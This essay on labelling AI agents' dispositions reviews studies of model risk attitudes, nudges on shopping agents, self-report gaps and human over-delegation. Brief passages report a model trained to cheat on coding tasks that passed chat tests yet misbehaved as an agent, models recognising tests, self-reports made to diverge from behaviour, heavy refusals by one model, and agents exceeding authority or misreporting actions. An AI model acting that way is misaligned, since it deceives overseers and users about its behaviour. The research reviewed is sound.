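Even when every choice is about money, a model's caution can depend on the amount. Claude Sonnet 5 was risk-neutral when Mikaelson and colleagues offered it tokens, but it was cautious with dollars, and more so at higher stakes. It would accept as little as about $9 for certain in place of an even chance of $5 or $15, and about $7.6 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral at the smallest stakes but would give up about 8% of the expected value to avoid risk at the largest. Five of nine models were also more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves.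 Kimi K3, for example, switched to the sure amount at 7.8 tokens when choosing for a person and at 9.6 when choosing for itself.

In nearly all of 13 realistic stories about subjects such as medicine, farming and an AI system's own resources, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose much as they would with the numbers alone. The exception was a story in which the model managed a pension fund for teachers and had to choose between a sure return, such as 5.5% a year, and an even chance of 12% or 2%. The gamble returns 7% on average, but all three models were clearly more cautious than the numbers alone would predict. A label based on coin tosses would therefore describe them well on crops but badly on savings, where Nadia has most to lose. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 stories, so a single figure would often misdescribe it.

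That caution may be sensible, since a bad decade for a pension fund harms people who cannot easily recover. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that different situations may call for different attitudes to risk. But the better an agent adapts to its situation, the less we can learn about it from one number.

A model can also choose consistently within a test without acting on the same preferences outside it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94% of its other choices of the same kind, averaged over seven models. The paper's subtitle nonetheless refers to a "utility-behavior gap". Abels and colleagues found that their test results did not consistently predict how models played games about shared resources. They checked the final rounds separately because players have no future moves to plan for there. The predictions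 were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the model earned for itself, which is close to what a label's fairness line would report.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from inside four small open-weight models, which played one game about turning over cards and another about inflating a balloon. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that separated bold from cautious choices in one game. Strengthening it had a large effect on play in that game, but only 7% of the effect carried over to the other. These models showed little sign of a single risk attitude behind both games.

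### What sways a shopping agent

Agents make choices on web pages full of ratings, prices and sales talk. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built software that rewrites a web page before the agent reads it. They gave agents a mock online shop with two product pages open in separate tabs and told them to put the better product in the cart. Both products were in the same category, their ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100, and their prices were within 50% of each other. Some pages had an added line, called a nudge, such as "This product is a best seller!"

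Each model faced 1,500 basic trials, which combined 50 pairs of products, ten nudges and three conditions (no nudge, or a nudge on either product). The whole study covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the same set. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| Feature | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 Nano |
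|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 2.9 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.5 | 32.5 | −0.9 |
| Nudge | 9.9 | 13.4 | 37.2 | 0.5 |
| Viewed first | 4.0 | 16.7 | −9.2 | 88.8 |

For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating added between 34 and 81 points. GPT-4.1 Nano barely responded to anything except the order of the products, and nearly always chose the first. Among people, only the nudges had a statistically significant effect.

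The effects also depended on what else differed between the products. When Cherep and colleagues chose pairs with equal ratings, the effect of a lower price on Llama 4 Maverick rose from 30 points to 93. When they made prices equal too, the effect of a nudge on GPT-5 rose from 13 points to 53. They infer that agents apply simple rules in order, comparing ratings first and then prices if the ratings are equal. A label could therefore correctly report Maverick's "price sensitivity" as either 30 or 93 points, depending on whether the tested products had equal ratings.

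These findings suggest how a real setting could outweigh an agent's risk attitude, time preference or fairness, though they don't measure any of the three. If a travel site marks the flight with the tight connection as a best seller, the badge may affect Nadia's booking more than the agent's attitude to risk does.

A buyer might want her agent to follow ratings, though, and following a recommendation does her little harm when two products have the same price and rating. The comparison with people is rough, because 30 participants give imprecise averages and none of them saw the equalized pairs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but context still mattered in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), where the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product after a cue about pleasure as after one about usefulness. The strongest cue described the purchase as a special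 treat, from which an agent could arguably learn something about what the buyer wants.

### Set-ups and updates

Cherep and colleagues tested six models as shopping agents and found that a single sentence about the user changed the agents' behaviour drastically. The agents let price dominate and largely ignored other features when told that "the user is on a tight budget", and they almost stopped responding to expert recommendations when told that the user distrusts experts. The researchers compare these profiles to switches. This gives Nadia some control, but if she mentions a mild preference for saving money, the agent could choose the cheapest product when she would have paid a little more for a better one. A score measured without instructions may also stop describing the agent's behaviour as soon as she says anything relevant.

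She also cannot see the standing instructions that a company gives its agent, which matter too. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), plain prompts produced risk-seeking scores in the mid-to-high 20s. Prompts to be cautious lowered the scores to the low 20s, and prompts to be aggressive raised them to between 30 and 45. Two companies could build agents on the same model and need different labels, so testers should examine the finished product.

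A test run with reasoning switched on can miss a disposition that appears when reasoning is off. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share rose. The label covers different dispositions, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models choosing between gambles without a thinking step often hardly responded to differences in expected value. Kaplan notes that operators shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a label should state the reasoning setting used in the test and give results for both settings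 if users may get either.

There is less evidence about tool use and long tasks. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment with a model that had learned to cheat during training on coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style questions made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A good result in a question-and-answer test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it spends an hour searching, comparing and paying.

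An update can make even a carefully tested label wrong. Allouah and colleagues found that the Google update that reversed one shopping agent's preference for page position also cut the market shares of two products by about 25%. Claude Opus 5 answered all 17,750 questions that Mikaelson and colleagues asked it, so a label for that model could not have predicted how often its successor, Opus 5.5, would refuse. Opus 5.5 refused 33% of the time in stories about human affairs and 70% in stories about AI systems. In one of those stories, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

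Buyers may not know that a model has been updated, because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### What models report about themselves

Models' self-descriptions are a poor guide to their behaviour, so asking a model how cautious it is would be a poor substitute for running thousands of trials, though much cheaper. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too often, and put them to each model 30 times. The answers were highly reliable, but when 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour, the average correlation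 between self-report and rating was only 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for how much a model writes was higher, at 0.40.

Even in people, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20, according to *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026). *The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly found that models' stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict what they did in tasks.

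Kocielnik and colleagues showed experimentally that models' questionnaire answers about risk can be changed separately from their behaviour. They altered the models' internal activity using patterns drawn from descriptions of risk-takers or broad personality profiles. This clearly changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but their play in the two games in none of 40. Patterns drawn from the models' own play mainly changed their play rather than their answers. By combining the two kinds of pattern, the researchers could make a model describe itself as cautious while it gambled more.

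The gap between the values a model states and the choices it makes depends partly on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in moral dilemmas. When models had to pick one of two values, the correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "it depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, which filtered out its weakest preferences. When models could give those answers in the dilemmas too, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models may have no firm preference for a label to report.

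The best evidence for self-report is in *Self-Interpretability*, where Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 imaginary characters, each with random priorities. One character, for instance, chose between flats according to five features such as ceiling height. The training text never stated these priorities, and the models described them in separate conversations from those in which they made choices. Their descriptions correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 respectively with the priorities that drove their choices. Further training on accurate descriptions raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, and improved the models' reports of priorities that nobody had trained into them.

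*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that the extra training may have taught the models facts about themselves, which they then recalled instead of observing how they decide. An accurate recalled fact is just as useful for a label, but it becomes wrong if the model's behaviour changes and the stored fact does not. Even a correlation of 0.74 accounts for only about 55% of the variation in priorities. A label's figures should therefore come from the agent's choices, with self-report used at most as a quick sign that something needs checking.

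### When a model recognizes the test

Choices are better evidence than self-descriptions, but they can mislead when a model can tell that it is being tested. Test questions often have neat numbers, no history and no visible consequences. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), recognising a test can bias the measurement in either direction. A model may behave well because evaluators are watching, or badly because it detects that nothing in the simulation is real.

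A test score can fail to predict what an agent will do even if the agent isn't deliberately deceiving anyone. A coin toss for tokens looks like a maths exercise, so a model trained on maths may calculate the expected value. When the choice involves a pension fund, the same model may instead draw on what it has learned about prudent investing. This could explain why models that were risk-neutral about tokens became cautious about the fund.

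Models carry the information needed to distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple detector read the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model. It is less clear how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Kaplan cites one study in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests gave no less sign of drift than the others, though Kaplan does not rule out an effect.

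The risk is greater for a public label, because its standard questions would soon be familiar and companies could train their models to answer them well. Testers can reduce this risk by hiding the measurement inside an ordinary task, such as booking a trip on a mock travel site that offers a choice of connections. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that answers about lotteries may not predict what models do as agents.

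### How far people's choices carry over

People are not very consistent across domains either. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studied 12,752 employees of the American aluminium company Alcoa. In 2004 each employee chose levels of health, drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and decided how to invest a 401(k) retirement account. These were real decisions involving substantial sums. The researchers ranked employees by how much risk they accepted in each area and compared the rankings.

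The average correlation between two areas was 0.19. If the rankings follow bell curves, someone more cautious than the typical colleague in one area has about a 56% chance of being more cautious in another, compared with 50% by chance. Similar choices were more strongly correlated, at 0.59 for the two kinds of disability insurance. The correlation between retirement investments and any kind of insurance was about 0.06 or less. One risk attitude could explain the choices of about 30% of employees across all six areas, in a simple model that let the general level of caution differ from area to area.

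Einav and colleagues found that an employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as a rich set of demographic facts, and they do not conclude that a general risk attitude is unimportant. Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond money*, also report that recent research finds an underlying tendency across domains.

There are good reasons to expect a label to do better than this, even though a weak guide can be better than none. People may be tempted to apply a standardized figure to every task, and an error in it affects everyone who uses the agent. Testers can also put an agent through thousands of choices in each domain, which nobody could do with an employee.

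The human evidence also raises a problem that a more consistent agent would not solve. If Nadia's own answer to the label's gamble is a poor guide to how she wants her savings invested, comparing it with the agent's answer will do little to help her spot a mismatch, however predictable the agent is. She needs the label to include a line on how the agent invests, which she can compare with her own wishes.

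### A range for each task, and an expiry date

A supporter of labels can accept most of this evidence and change the label. The new label could expire, and it could report a separate range for each kind of task, covering different wordings and stakes. The risk line might then look like this, again with made-up figures.

| Task left open | Trades an even chance of 100 or nothing for |
|---|---|
| Investing savings | a sure 33 to 40 |
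| Booking travel | a sure 44 to 49 |
| Buying goods | a sure 46 to 50 |
| Valid for | version 3.1 with reasoning on, sums up to 50,000 euros, until 30 June or the next update |

Giving each domain its own line is the best way to handle differences between domains. If Nadia would want at least 48 in each case, she can see that the agent is much more cautious than she is with savings and about right for travel. An average of the three lines would be about 44 and would hide this difference. The range also shows how uncertain each measurement is. If it ran from 33 to 49, she would learn that the agent's behaviour depends on details she hasn't specified, and she would have a reason to specify them.

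Giving a separate range for each kind of task makes the label more complicated. With three dispositions and three kinds of task, it needs nine ranges, or 18 if it separates results with reasoning on and off. The agent could show Nadia only the ranges for the task she is about to delegate, but someone would have to decide which tasks belong in the same category. The Alcoa employees' choices about insurance and retirement savings show that "money" would be too broad a category.

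The testing would also be expensive. Mikaelson and colleagues asked Opus 5 nearly 18,000 questions about risk alone, all with even odds, and a tester would have to repeat the work for every new version and for every company whose standing instructions differ. A fixed expiry date would not help if the developer changed the model the day after the test. The label would have to lapse whenever the model is updated, as Chen and colleagues propose for certificates, so companies would have to announce every change that could affect the agent's choices, including those they now make without changing the model's name.

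## What over-delegation is, and what causes it

An accurate, up-to-date label helps only if people delegate too many choices to an agent because they don't know its dispositions. To find out whether this happens, we need an exact test for over-delegation and a way to separate its causes.

### A test for over-delegation

Let V(own) be the value to a principal of the option she would choose herself, V(agent) the value to her of the option the agent would choose, and c the effort of deciding, all in the same units. Both values depend on her preferences and not on the agent's. She over-delegates if she hands over the choice when

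V(agent) < V(own) − c

and under-delegates if she keeps it when V(agent) is the larger side.

In the earlier choice between portfolio A, with a 6% return and a 15% standard deviation, and portfolio B, with 12% and 35%, A is worth 4.17 to Nadia and B is worth 2.42 if her aversion to risk, b, is 0.007. If deciding costs her 1, or roughly 200 euros of a year's return on her 20,000, choosing A herself yields 3.17. She should therefore use an agent that picks A, which gives her the full 4.17. Using an agent that picks B is over-delegation, because it leaves her about 150 euros worse off than deciding herself. If deciding cost her more than about 1.75, even the agent that picks B would be worth using.

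The test also works for agents that don't always make the same choice. An agent that picks A with probability q is worth 2.42 + 1.75q to Nadia, which is more than deciding alone is worth if q is above about 0.43. By the fitted rule, GPT-4o picks A about two times in three and passes, while Gemma 4 picks it about one time in five and fails. But if Nadia would pick B by accident one time in four, deciding alone is worth only 2.73, slightly less than using Gemma 4, which is worth 2.77.

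To use a label, Nadia must also know her own b, or at least her answer to a question that reveals it. If she wrongly believes that her b is 0.005, she will value B at about 5.2 and A at 4.7, so she will choose the agent that picks B even after reading an accurate label.

The test is about expected value, so a bad year in the market does not prove that she over-delegated. She also usually has to delegate before she knows which choices will come up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating can be rational if the agent does well enough on the problems that are likely to arise. Even a somewhat misaligned agent may be worth using if its abilities create better opportunities. Park cites the economist Wouter Dessein's result that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. How close they need to be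 depends on what else the agent contributes.

### Four causes

Nadia might overrate the agent's skill, for example by expecting it to find a lower price than it does. She might not know its disposition, and so expect it to pick A when it will pick B. She might want to save effort, or to shift the blame if things go wrong.

Saving effort is often a good reason to delegate, and c already includes it. It leads to over-delegation only if Nadia overestimates the work involved or values one free evening too highly relative to years of returns. Avoiding blame is harder to classify. If she hands over her savings so that a loss won't be her fault, she gains some relief, which we could count as part of c. Much apparent over-delegation would then be reasonable. Most experiments measure only money, so such delegation looks like a mistake in their results.

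A label can correct only Nadia's ignorance of the agent's disposition, because it doesn't describe the agent's skill or make deciding any easier or less worrying.

### People expect agents to choose as they would

The best evidence that dispositions are hidden from users comes from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025). The researchers had 300 Americans make nine choices for real money and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose for a busy user. A prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice earned a bonus. The table shows the averages for four of the choices.

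| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest sum in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |

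In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In the first gamble, participants expected the AI to be slightly bolder than they were, but it was far more cautious.

Participants also expected the AI to share their individual preferences. For every 10 tokens more that a participant bet in the first gamble, their prediction of the AI's bet was about 4 tokens higher. The same pattern appeared in a gift problem that participants had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating remembered answers. People with more experience of AI did not predict GPT-4o's choices any better. When He and colleagues asked 300 other people to predict human choices, those participants projected their own preferences about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

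He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this error leads to over-delegation. Suppose that Nadia's loss is the square of the distance between her ideal choice and the agent's. If the agent's choice is 10 units away, she loses 100. If she assumes it is 40% closer to hers than it is, which is typical of the experiment, she thinks it is 6 units away and expects to lose 36. She will delegate whenever the burden of deciding herself, measured on the same scale, exceeds 36, though she should do so only when it exceeds 100. Her error therefore leads her to over-delegate only when that burden is between 36 and 100.

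In the model, people with more unusual preferences can also end up better off. Suppose deciding carefully is too much work and a quick guess loses 400 on average. Someone whose preferences are 33 units from the agent's expects to lose 392 by delegating, so she delegates and actually loses 1,089. Someone 34 units away expects to lose 416, so she guesses and loses only 400. A better-aligned agent can also leave people worse off, because they may respond by delegating too much.

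The over-delegation here is a prediction of the theoretical model, since participants in the experiment could not delegate. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it answered without reasoning first. But newer models would not necessarily be easier to predict. One that maximized expected value would bet everything in both gambles, which is even further from what participants predicted than GPT-4o's bets were.

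There is some evidence that people act on such beliefs. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 82% of participants delegated to an agent they expected to do at least as well as the alternative. But only 56% delegated to the one that did better, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

### Project Deal and differences in skill

People also find it hard to judge an agent's skill. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people delegated more when they were more confident in an AI's accuracy, and that they revised their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted.

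Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice when a less capable agent represents them. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded for them in four parallel markets without consulting them. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

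In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

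Participants, however, rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

These ratings are weaker evidence of blindness than they seem. A buyer can think $14 is a fair price for a book even if a better agent would have paid $12, and 28 people are too few to reveal a modest preference. The experiment also doesn't show over-delegation, because nobody bargained for themselves as a comparison and many people would gladly give up $2 or $3 to avoid haggling with a colleague.

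Project Deal compared bargaining skill, and a line about fairness on a label would not have revealed that Haiku was the weaker bargainer. But prices alone don't show whether an agent bargained poorly or was generous, because the seller gets less either way. These sellers gave little sign of noticing, even after they saw the results from all four markets. If an agent's generosity were costing Nadia money, she probably couldn't tell from her own purchases. That supports telling people about dispositions in advance, but it doesn't show that they would delegate less.

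Telling the agent to bargain harder might not help either. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale, the prices buyers paid, or the prices sellers got after accounting for their higher asking prices.

### Delegating when the agent's disposition doesn't matter

Experiments with human investors show how much people delegate for other reasons. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2023) gave 589 people in Britain three kinds of investment task. The trivial task was a choice between two versions of one bet, such as winning on heads or on tails. In the simple task, participants chose among six lotteries, and in the complex task they built a portfolio from them. They could pay a fee of 10 pence or £1 to have one of five earlier participants, called experts, make the last choice of each kind for them.

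About half of participants delegated the trivial choice, in which skill and risk attitude made no difference and delegating saved almost no effort. About half also delegated the simple choice, and about 60% delegated the complex one. Freer and colleagues attribute the extra delegation in the complex task to saving effort, and delegation of the trivial choice to shifting blame, a term they use broadly to include any reluctance to decide.

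Some of the trivial delegation may just be careless clicking, since someone who answers at random also delegates half the time. Freer and colleagues checked for this by looking at the 57% of participants who never switched from delegating an easier task to keeping a harder one, and about 30% of them still delegated the trivial choice. But if everyone had clicked at random at the overall rates, about 55% would have passed this check and 27% of those would have delegated the trivial choice, so the check doesn't rule out carelessness. Participants did pay attention when choosing an expert, though. They chose the highest earners in large numbers when the screen showed experts' past earnings but not the quality of their decisions, and almost entirely avoided those same experts when it showed quality but not earnings.

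The screen also showed each expert's appetite for risk as low, medium or high, much as a simple behavioural label might. Participants' own attitudes to risk did not correlate with those of the experts they chose. When participants could see all the information, they most often chose the expert with the highest past earnings, a low quality rating and a high appetite for risk. This suggests that people who know an agent's disposition may not look for one that matches their own.

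Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, ruled out saving effort as a reason to delegate in a different way. They had 550 Swedes make 25 investment decisions and only then offered to replace those decisions with an agent's, so delegating saved no work. Participants who delegated also chose how much risk the agent should take, on a scale from 1 to 4, which made them less uncertain about its risk attitude. Even so, 38% of those offered an investment algorithm delegated to it, compared with 26% of those offered a finance professional who would earn the same as the client and 17% of those offered one on a flat fee.

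Trust in algorithms was the strongest predictor of delegation. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher were about 17 percentage points more likely to delegate to an algorithm. The same difference in readiness to shift blame added about 4.5 points across all three groups, and a person's own risk tolerance had no detectable effect. People who made poorer investment decisions also delegated more, and some of them probably gained by it, so not all of this delegation was over-delegation.

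Avoiding responsibility can also change what people ask an agent to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% of those who wrote exact rules for a machine and 50% of those who chose example data to train it. Only 15% were honest when they set a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat.

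When delegation was optional, Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate if the method of instructing the AI was vaguer, but about half delegated with each method. Being able to avoid responsibility affected how participants instructed the AI more than whether they delegated. This cheating also doesn't count as over-delegation here, because a principal who wants the extra money gets it.

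In another study by Köbis and colleagues, participants who saw agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar result by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, whose principals tended to choose the agents that would give away the least in a version of the dictator game. People can select an agent by its disposition when they expect to profit from doing so. A fairness line on a label might therefore help Nadia find a tougher bargainer, though sellers would have less reason to welcome it.

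### People also keep too much

Some experiments find the opposite error, in which people delegate too little. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening had participants act as a boss who could keep the right to choose a project or pass it to a subordinate. Many kept it even when passing it on would have earned them more. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz measured how much people value control for its own sake. Most participants would give up the decision only in return for a better gamble.

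Whether this is under-delegation depends on whether we count the pleasure of control. If control is worth 1 to Nadia, it cancels out the effort of choosing a portfolio, and deciding alone is worth 4.17, the same as delegating to an agent that always picks A. A label showing a perfect match would then give her no reason to delegate.

People are also selective about what they would delegate to AI agents. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. For nine tasks from different areas of life, respondents said how much an AI should do if it could do the whole task. Only 15% of answers were "the entire amount", and 16% were "none". The average was highest for travel and lowest for mental health. For personal finance, 17% of answers were "the entire amount" and 19% were "none". Trust in the agent was again the strongest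 predictor of how much people would delegate, while concern about privacy made no independent difference.

Many respondents wanted the agent to do much of the work but ask before committing to anything. If Nadia's agent shows her the flight before paying, she can spot a tight connection without knowing anything about the agent's attitude to risk. But the respondents were answering about imagined tasks, and people may approve routine purchases without looking.

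People were less selective about what they delegated when they used a working system. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 students complete 16 tasks on a website, and gave about two thirds of the students an AI assistant. The assistant reduced clicking and scrolling but did not save a significant amount of time. Students did not avoid delegating riskier operations, such as deletions. Differences between individuals explained about half the variation in how much they used the assistant, far more than differences between tasks did. If delegation is largely a personal habit, information about a particular agent may have little effect on how much people delegate.

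Studies of regret suggest that people object most when an agent exceeds its authority. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send emails and change files. Students regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them what it was about to do, even if they rated the result a success. Sending an email to a professor caused the sharpest drop in trust, to 3.1 out of 5, and their desire to approve actions beforehand reached 4.65. The students complained about permission, which a label for risk, time and fairness would not cover.

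Complaints are a poor guide to hidden dispositions because people can only complain about what they notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't want. Examples included agents exceeding their authority, misreporting their actions and using up resources without making progress. When 73 experienced users then rated such failures, they considered the most severe ones the hardest to notice. An overly cautious investment could be even harder to notice, since nothing visibly goes wrong.

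### How much hidden dispositions explain

None of these experiments measures what share of over-delegation comes from hidden dispositions. To do that, researchers would have to let people delegate real choices with and without knowing an agent's dispositions, and compare the results with each person's own preferences and effort.

Misjudging what an AI will choose seems most likely to explain only a minority of over-delegation. About half of Freer and colleagues' participants delegated a choice in which no disposition could matter, and more than a third of the Swedes who were offered an algorithm used it when they could set its risk level themselves. Trust was the strongest predictor of delegation in both the Swedish experiment and the American survey. People badly misjudge what an AI will choose, but this error leads to over-delegation only when the effort of deciding falls within a certain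 range.

That range is wider when more is at stake. The evening Nadia saves may make up for the 50 euros she loses on her airline points. But if the agent puts her savings in portfolio B, the mismatch costs her the equivalent of about 350 euros a year, and few people would pay that much to avoid comparing two portfolios. Hidden dispositions probably matter most in large, open-ended decisions like this one, when the user's preferences differ from the agent's more than the user realizes.

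## Whether people read and understand disclosures

A label can help Nadia only if she reads it before she hands over her savings and can work out from it what the agent would choose. People click past short texts they would have understood, and they misunderstand others even after reading them carefully.

### Terms that almost nobody opens

Online shoppers almost never open the licence terms of the software they buy. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used similar browsing records and found that putting the terms in a more visible place had little effect on how many people read them.

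Bakos and colleagues tested the theory that a few careful readers protect everyone, because sellers who want their business must offer decent terms to all. One or two readers in 1,000 are probably too few to have that effect. The theory also fits behavioural labels poorly, because people want different amounts of risk, whereas nobody wants an unfair contract. If a few careful readers persuaded a company to make its agent bolder, the agent might suit Nadia less.

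People also accept terms they would presumably refuse if they read them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken about 15 minutes to read, and 93% agreed to them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency, and to take a user's first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed these clauses.

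Fifty-one seconds is enough time to read a short label. The sample label has 66 words, which take about 16 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. But length isn't the only obstacle. Cookie banners are also short, and people don't read them much more carefully than longer disclosures.

### Cookie banners

Cookies are small files that let a website recognize a browser. Under EU law, a site needs the visitor's consent to store cookies that its service doesn't require, so it shows a banner asking for permission. Like a behavioural label, the banner appears just when people are trying to do something else.

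Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the consent banner on a German shopping website and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. The banner's position clearly mattered. When it was in the bottom left corner, 37% of visitors responded to it, compared with 3% when it was a thin bar across the top. Response rates were low partly because most visitors left the site within ten seconds.

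When people did respond, their answers depended largely on the default settings. Some banners listed purposes such as advertising or named the outside companies involved, with a box to tick for each. About 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, but fewer than 0.1% did when they had to tick the boxes themselves. Utz and colleagues found the same pattern in about 3 million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other sites. Of those users, 99% accepted all categories when the boxes were ticked in advance and 6% when they were not, so most of them cannot have been weighing up what the banner told them.

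Changing the text made little difference. Replacing "uses cookies" with "collects your data" had a small effect, and adding a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect. Of 61 survey respondents who had clicked on the banner, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them, and only 11 said they did so to protect their privacy. Of 49 who had not clicked, 20 hadn't noticed it. Very few visitors answered the survey, so these figures give only a rough idea of people's motives.

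Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (*Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, 2020) added consent pop-ups to the everyday browsing of 40 people in the United States. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the chance of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. People did not go beyond the first page in about 93% of interactions, and they chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. Most participants were young and well educated, so other people may pay even less attention.

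Participants answered a pop-up that blocked the page more often than a bar that didn't, ignoring the pop-up 28 times and the bar 106 times. Among those who answered, the same share consented in both cases. Requiring Nadia to dismiss a label before her agent starts work would therefore make her click, but she might not read it.

These results are evidence against the longer label, which has nine or more ranges for different tasks. Almost nobody would see anything behind a "more details" link. The agent should show only the line about the current task, on the same screen as the button that approves the task. The risk line and its heading total 22 words, which take about five seconds to read. Visitors to the German site typically took four or five seconds to answer a simple banner, so even one line is likely to take all the time that many people will give it.

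Consent banners on real websites are often worse than they need to be. Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 British websites and found that only 11.8% met three basic legal conditions, including making refusal as easy as acceptance. Where sites described the companies that tracked visitors, the descriptions averaged almost 8,000 words. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) reports that manipulative designs have persisted for years and that new kinds have appeared.

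### Europe's plan for fewer banners

People may also become indifferent to consent requests because they see so many of them, a possibility raised in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people state their choice once, for example in their browser, and requiring websites to obey it. The makers of large browsers would have had four years to add the setting.

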